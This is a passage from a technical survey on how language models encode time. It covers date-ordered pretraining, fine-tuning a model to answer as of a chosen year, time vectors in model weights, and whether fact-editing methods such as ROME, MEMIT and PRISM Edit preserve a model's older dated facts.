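Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, also trained models on web text in date order, to prevent later events from influencing financial forecasts. Their larger model, PIT-4B, has 4 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. They released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) for the end of each year from 2013 to 2024.

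The 2024 checkpoint averaged 58.1% on seven common-sense benchmarks, compared with 48.9% for ChronoGPT and 66.1% for LLaMA 7B, which had no date restriction. Kelly and colleagues say that removing future knowledge reduces performance very little. The eight-point gap with LLaMA 7B is noticeable, but that model also has nearly twice as many parameters, so the date restriction may not be the cause.

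Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, used the checkpoints for 2017 to 2024 to study which kinds of knowledge models learn late in training. They gave each checkpoint the same 16,239 benchmark questions with their correct answers. For each question, they measured how much the loss varied across checkpoints by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. They interpret high variation as a sign that the relevant knowledge is more common in some years' web text than in others.

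They then followed six other models through training. By the end, these models did better on the most variable third of questions than on the least variable third in 34 of 36 comparisons, by an average of 7.3 points on a scale where guessing scores 0. Adjusting for the average loss on each question reduced the advantage to 3.7 points, and further adjustments for difficulty reduced it to 1.4.

A simpler explanation for the pattern may be the amount of training. Kelly and colleagues describe training on a single stream of text in date order, so a later checkpoint has probably also had more training. A question could then show high variation because the model learned the answer late, and other models might learn it late for the same reason. One of the highly variable items is about baked goods turning golden brown when they are done, a fact that did not change between 2017 and 2024.

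Su and colleagues don't compare ordered with shuffled training data, and they don't ask questions whose answers differ between years. Their results therefore provide no evidence on whether training on events in chronological order teaches a model when facts held.

### Fine-tuning a model to a chosen year

After pre-training, developers can also change which period a model answers for. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) call this temporal alignment in *Set the Clock*. They collected 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023, and put them to models without giving a year. Llama 2 70B's answers best matched the correct answers for 2019, although its pre-training data ran to September 2022.

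They then fine-tuned it on 5,000 questions with the answers for a chosen year. The questions still didn't mention the year, and the test questions came from different Wikipedia pages. The scores below measure word overlap with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. For the last column, any answer that was right at some point between 2000 and 2023 counts as correct.

| Version of Llama 2 70B | Answers for 2021 | Answers for 2022 | Any year's answer |
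|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.8 | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompted to answer as of 2022 | 23.9 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned to 2021 | 29.2 | 20.8 | 56.7 |
| Fine-tuned to 2022 | 23.7 | 27.9 | 55.4 |

Fine-tuning the model to answer as of 2022 raised its score for that year by 62%. It gave about as many answers that were correct for some year as before, but more of them were correct for 2022. Fine-tuning on answers from random years didn't have this effect, so the improvement didn't come just from learning the question format.

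This is good evidence that models link facts to periods in a way that carries over between subjects. The 5,000 examples never state that the year is 2022, yet fine-tuning on them changes the model's answers about people and organisations they don't mention. The model couldn't make that change unless something in its weights already indicated which answers were more recent. The link is loose, however, because even after fine-tuning, the model's score for 2022 answers is only half its score when an answer from any year counts as correct.

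Prompting worked almost as well as fine-tuning, which seems mostly to make permanent what a prompt can do temporarily. Both differ from changing the year the model gives as the current one, which van Adrichem and colleagues did without changing its verb tenses.

Fine-tuning can also shift a model to an earlier year. Fine-tuning to 2010 raised the score for 2010 to 2.8 times the original. Such a model still isn't a substitute for one with a strict cutoff because it was pre-trained on later text, a limitation that *Time Machine GPT* (2024) points out for adapted models in general.

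Later work has tried to choose the year without fine-tuning. *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* (2025) runs a phrase such as "The year is 2010" through the model, records the hidden states before a chosen layer, multiplies them by a coefficient and adds them to the model's hidden states while it answers a question. Niwa and colleagues' results suggest a limit to this approach, because the average effect of a year on other subjects' hidden states reproduced at most about a quarter of its effect on a particular subject's hidden state.

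### Time vectors

Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, looked for time in the weights themselves. They fine-tuned copies of T5 on text from single years or months and subtracted the original weights:

*τ*(*t*) = *θ*(*t*) − *θ*(original)

A time vector is the difference between a model's weights after further training on text from one period and its original weights. Adding the vector to the original weights gives the model for that period. Vectors for neighbouring periods point in similar directions, and the more similar two years' vectors are, the better a model trained on one year predicts news from the other (correlations of 0.74 to 0.87 in absolute value).

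Averaging two models fine-tuned on different years can produce a model for a year in between. When identifying a politician's party from a tweet, models fine-tuned on 2015 or 2020 scored about 0.69 out of 1 on the years between, while the average of the two models scored 0.78. A model fine-tuned on the year being tested scored 0.83.

But averaging doesn't produce a model that performs well across several periods. For news from 2012 to 2016, averaging all the yearly vectors gave a perplexity of 34.7, slightly worse than the best single-year model (34.5) and much worse than one model trained on all the years shuffled together (29.2). This is consistent with Fabre and colleagues' failure to recover old facts by averaging. Averaging the weights for two periods seems to produce a model suited to a time between them, but answering dated questions requires a model to keep the facts from each period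 separate.

Time vectors also reflect much more than facts. A model trained on news from one month has a small advantage on the same month in other years, presumably because topics such as holidays and sports seasons recur. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) also finds that performance declines smoothly as training and test text move apart in time. The decline is steeper for models trained on the past and tested on the future than the other way round.

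### Whether an update preserves the past

Ronaldo moved from Juventus to Manchester United in 2021, but it is still true that he played for Juventus in 2019. A good update after the move should change a model's answer about his current club and keep its answer about 2019. Many editing methods don't distinguish between the two, because they look for the place where a model stores an association and write a new answer there.

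The forgetting figures so far cover only facts about other people. Zhao and Zhu separately measured how four published editing methods affect the history of the person being updated. The table shows how much of that person's dated history changed after an edit to the latest value.

| Editor | Mixed training | Fully shuffled training |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 81.8% | 80.2% |
| MEMIT | 14.8% | 22.1% |
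| AlphaEdit | 16.0% | 24.7% |
| ENCORE | 14.5% | 18.8% |

ROME, the oldest of the four editing methods, overwrites most past facts. The other three preserve at least three-quarters of them, although none was designed to do so. The mixed training seems to help these three preserve slightly more, but only AlphaEdit's improvement is statistically clear. The models tested were small and trained on records of invented people for every year, so real models may lose past facts more easily.

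Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *PRISM Edit* that editors of this kind face a geometric obstacle. They studied Llama 3 8B on 500 dated facts, adding noise to either the subject or the year and then restoring one activation at a time. When the noise was on the subject, restoring the MLP outputs at its last token in layers 4 to 8 helped most, which is roughly where standard editors make their changes. When the noise was on the year, restoring those outputs did almost nothing. The hidden states at the subject were also nearly the same for different years, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97.

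If *k* is the input to the edited layer and Δ*W* the change in its weights, then

‖Δ*W* *k*(new) − Δ*W* *k*(old)‖ ≤ ‖Δ*W*‖ ‖*k*(new) − *k*(old)‖

When the inputs for the two years are nearly identical, the edit must add nearly the same thing to both. Huang and colleagues conclude that an edit at this point can't write different answers for different dates.

That conclusion is too strong. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.97 still differ by about 24% of that length. An edit could use this difference, though it might need large weight changes that damage other facts. Niwa and colleagues also found that the year alters the subject's state in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. The two findings are compatible, because they saw the strongest effect in the middle layers, after the layers that editing methods usually change.

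PRISM Edit writes a single vector for the subject and relies on the rest of the model to read it differently depending on the year. It chooses the change *δ* by minimising

loss(new answer, new date) + *λ* loss(old answer, old date) + loss(new answer, no date) + penalty

The third term makes the new answer the default, and the penalty discourages large changes and damage to other facts.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 22,708 records of changes, each dated to the day. On Llama 3, it beat the best earlier editing method by 33.7 points on undated questions and by 23.3 points on a combined measure called temporal consistency. When they blocked the attention route that carries the year in layers 2 to 8 of the edited model, temporal consistency fell from 74 to 23, while accuracy on undated questions stayed the same. The edited model therefore uses the date to choose between the two answers.

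Still, PRISM Edit preserves the old fact by teaching it again alongside the new one. An editor has to know the previous answer and a date when it was true, and editing facts about a player with five former clubs may require a term for each club. The method doesn't look for a stored end date that a single edit could move, and it could work even if the model stores no such date.
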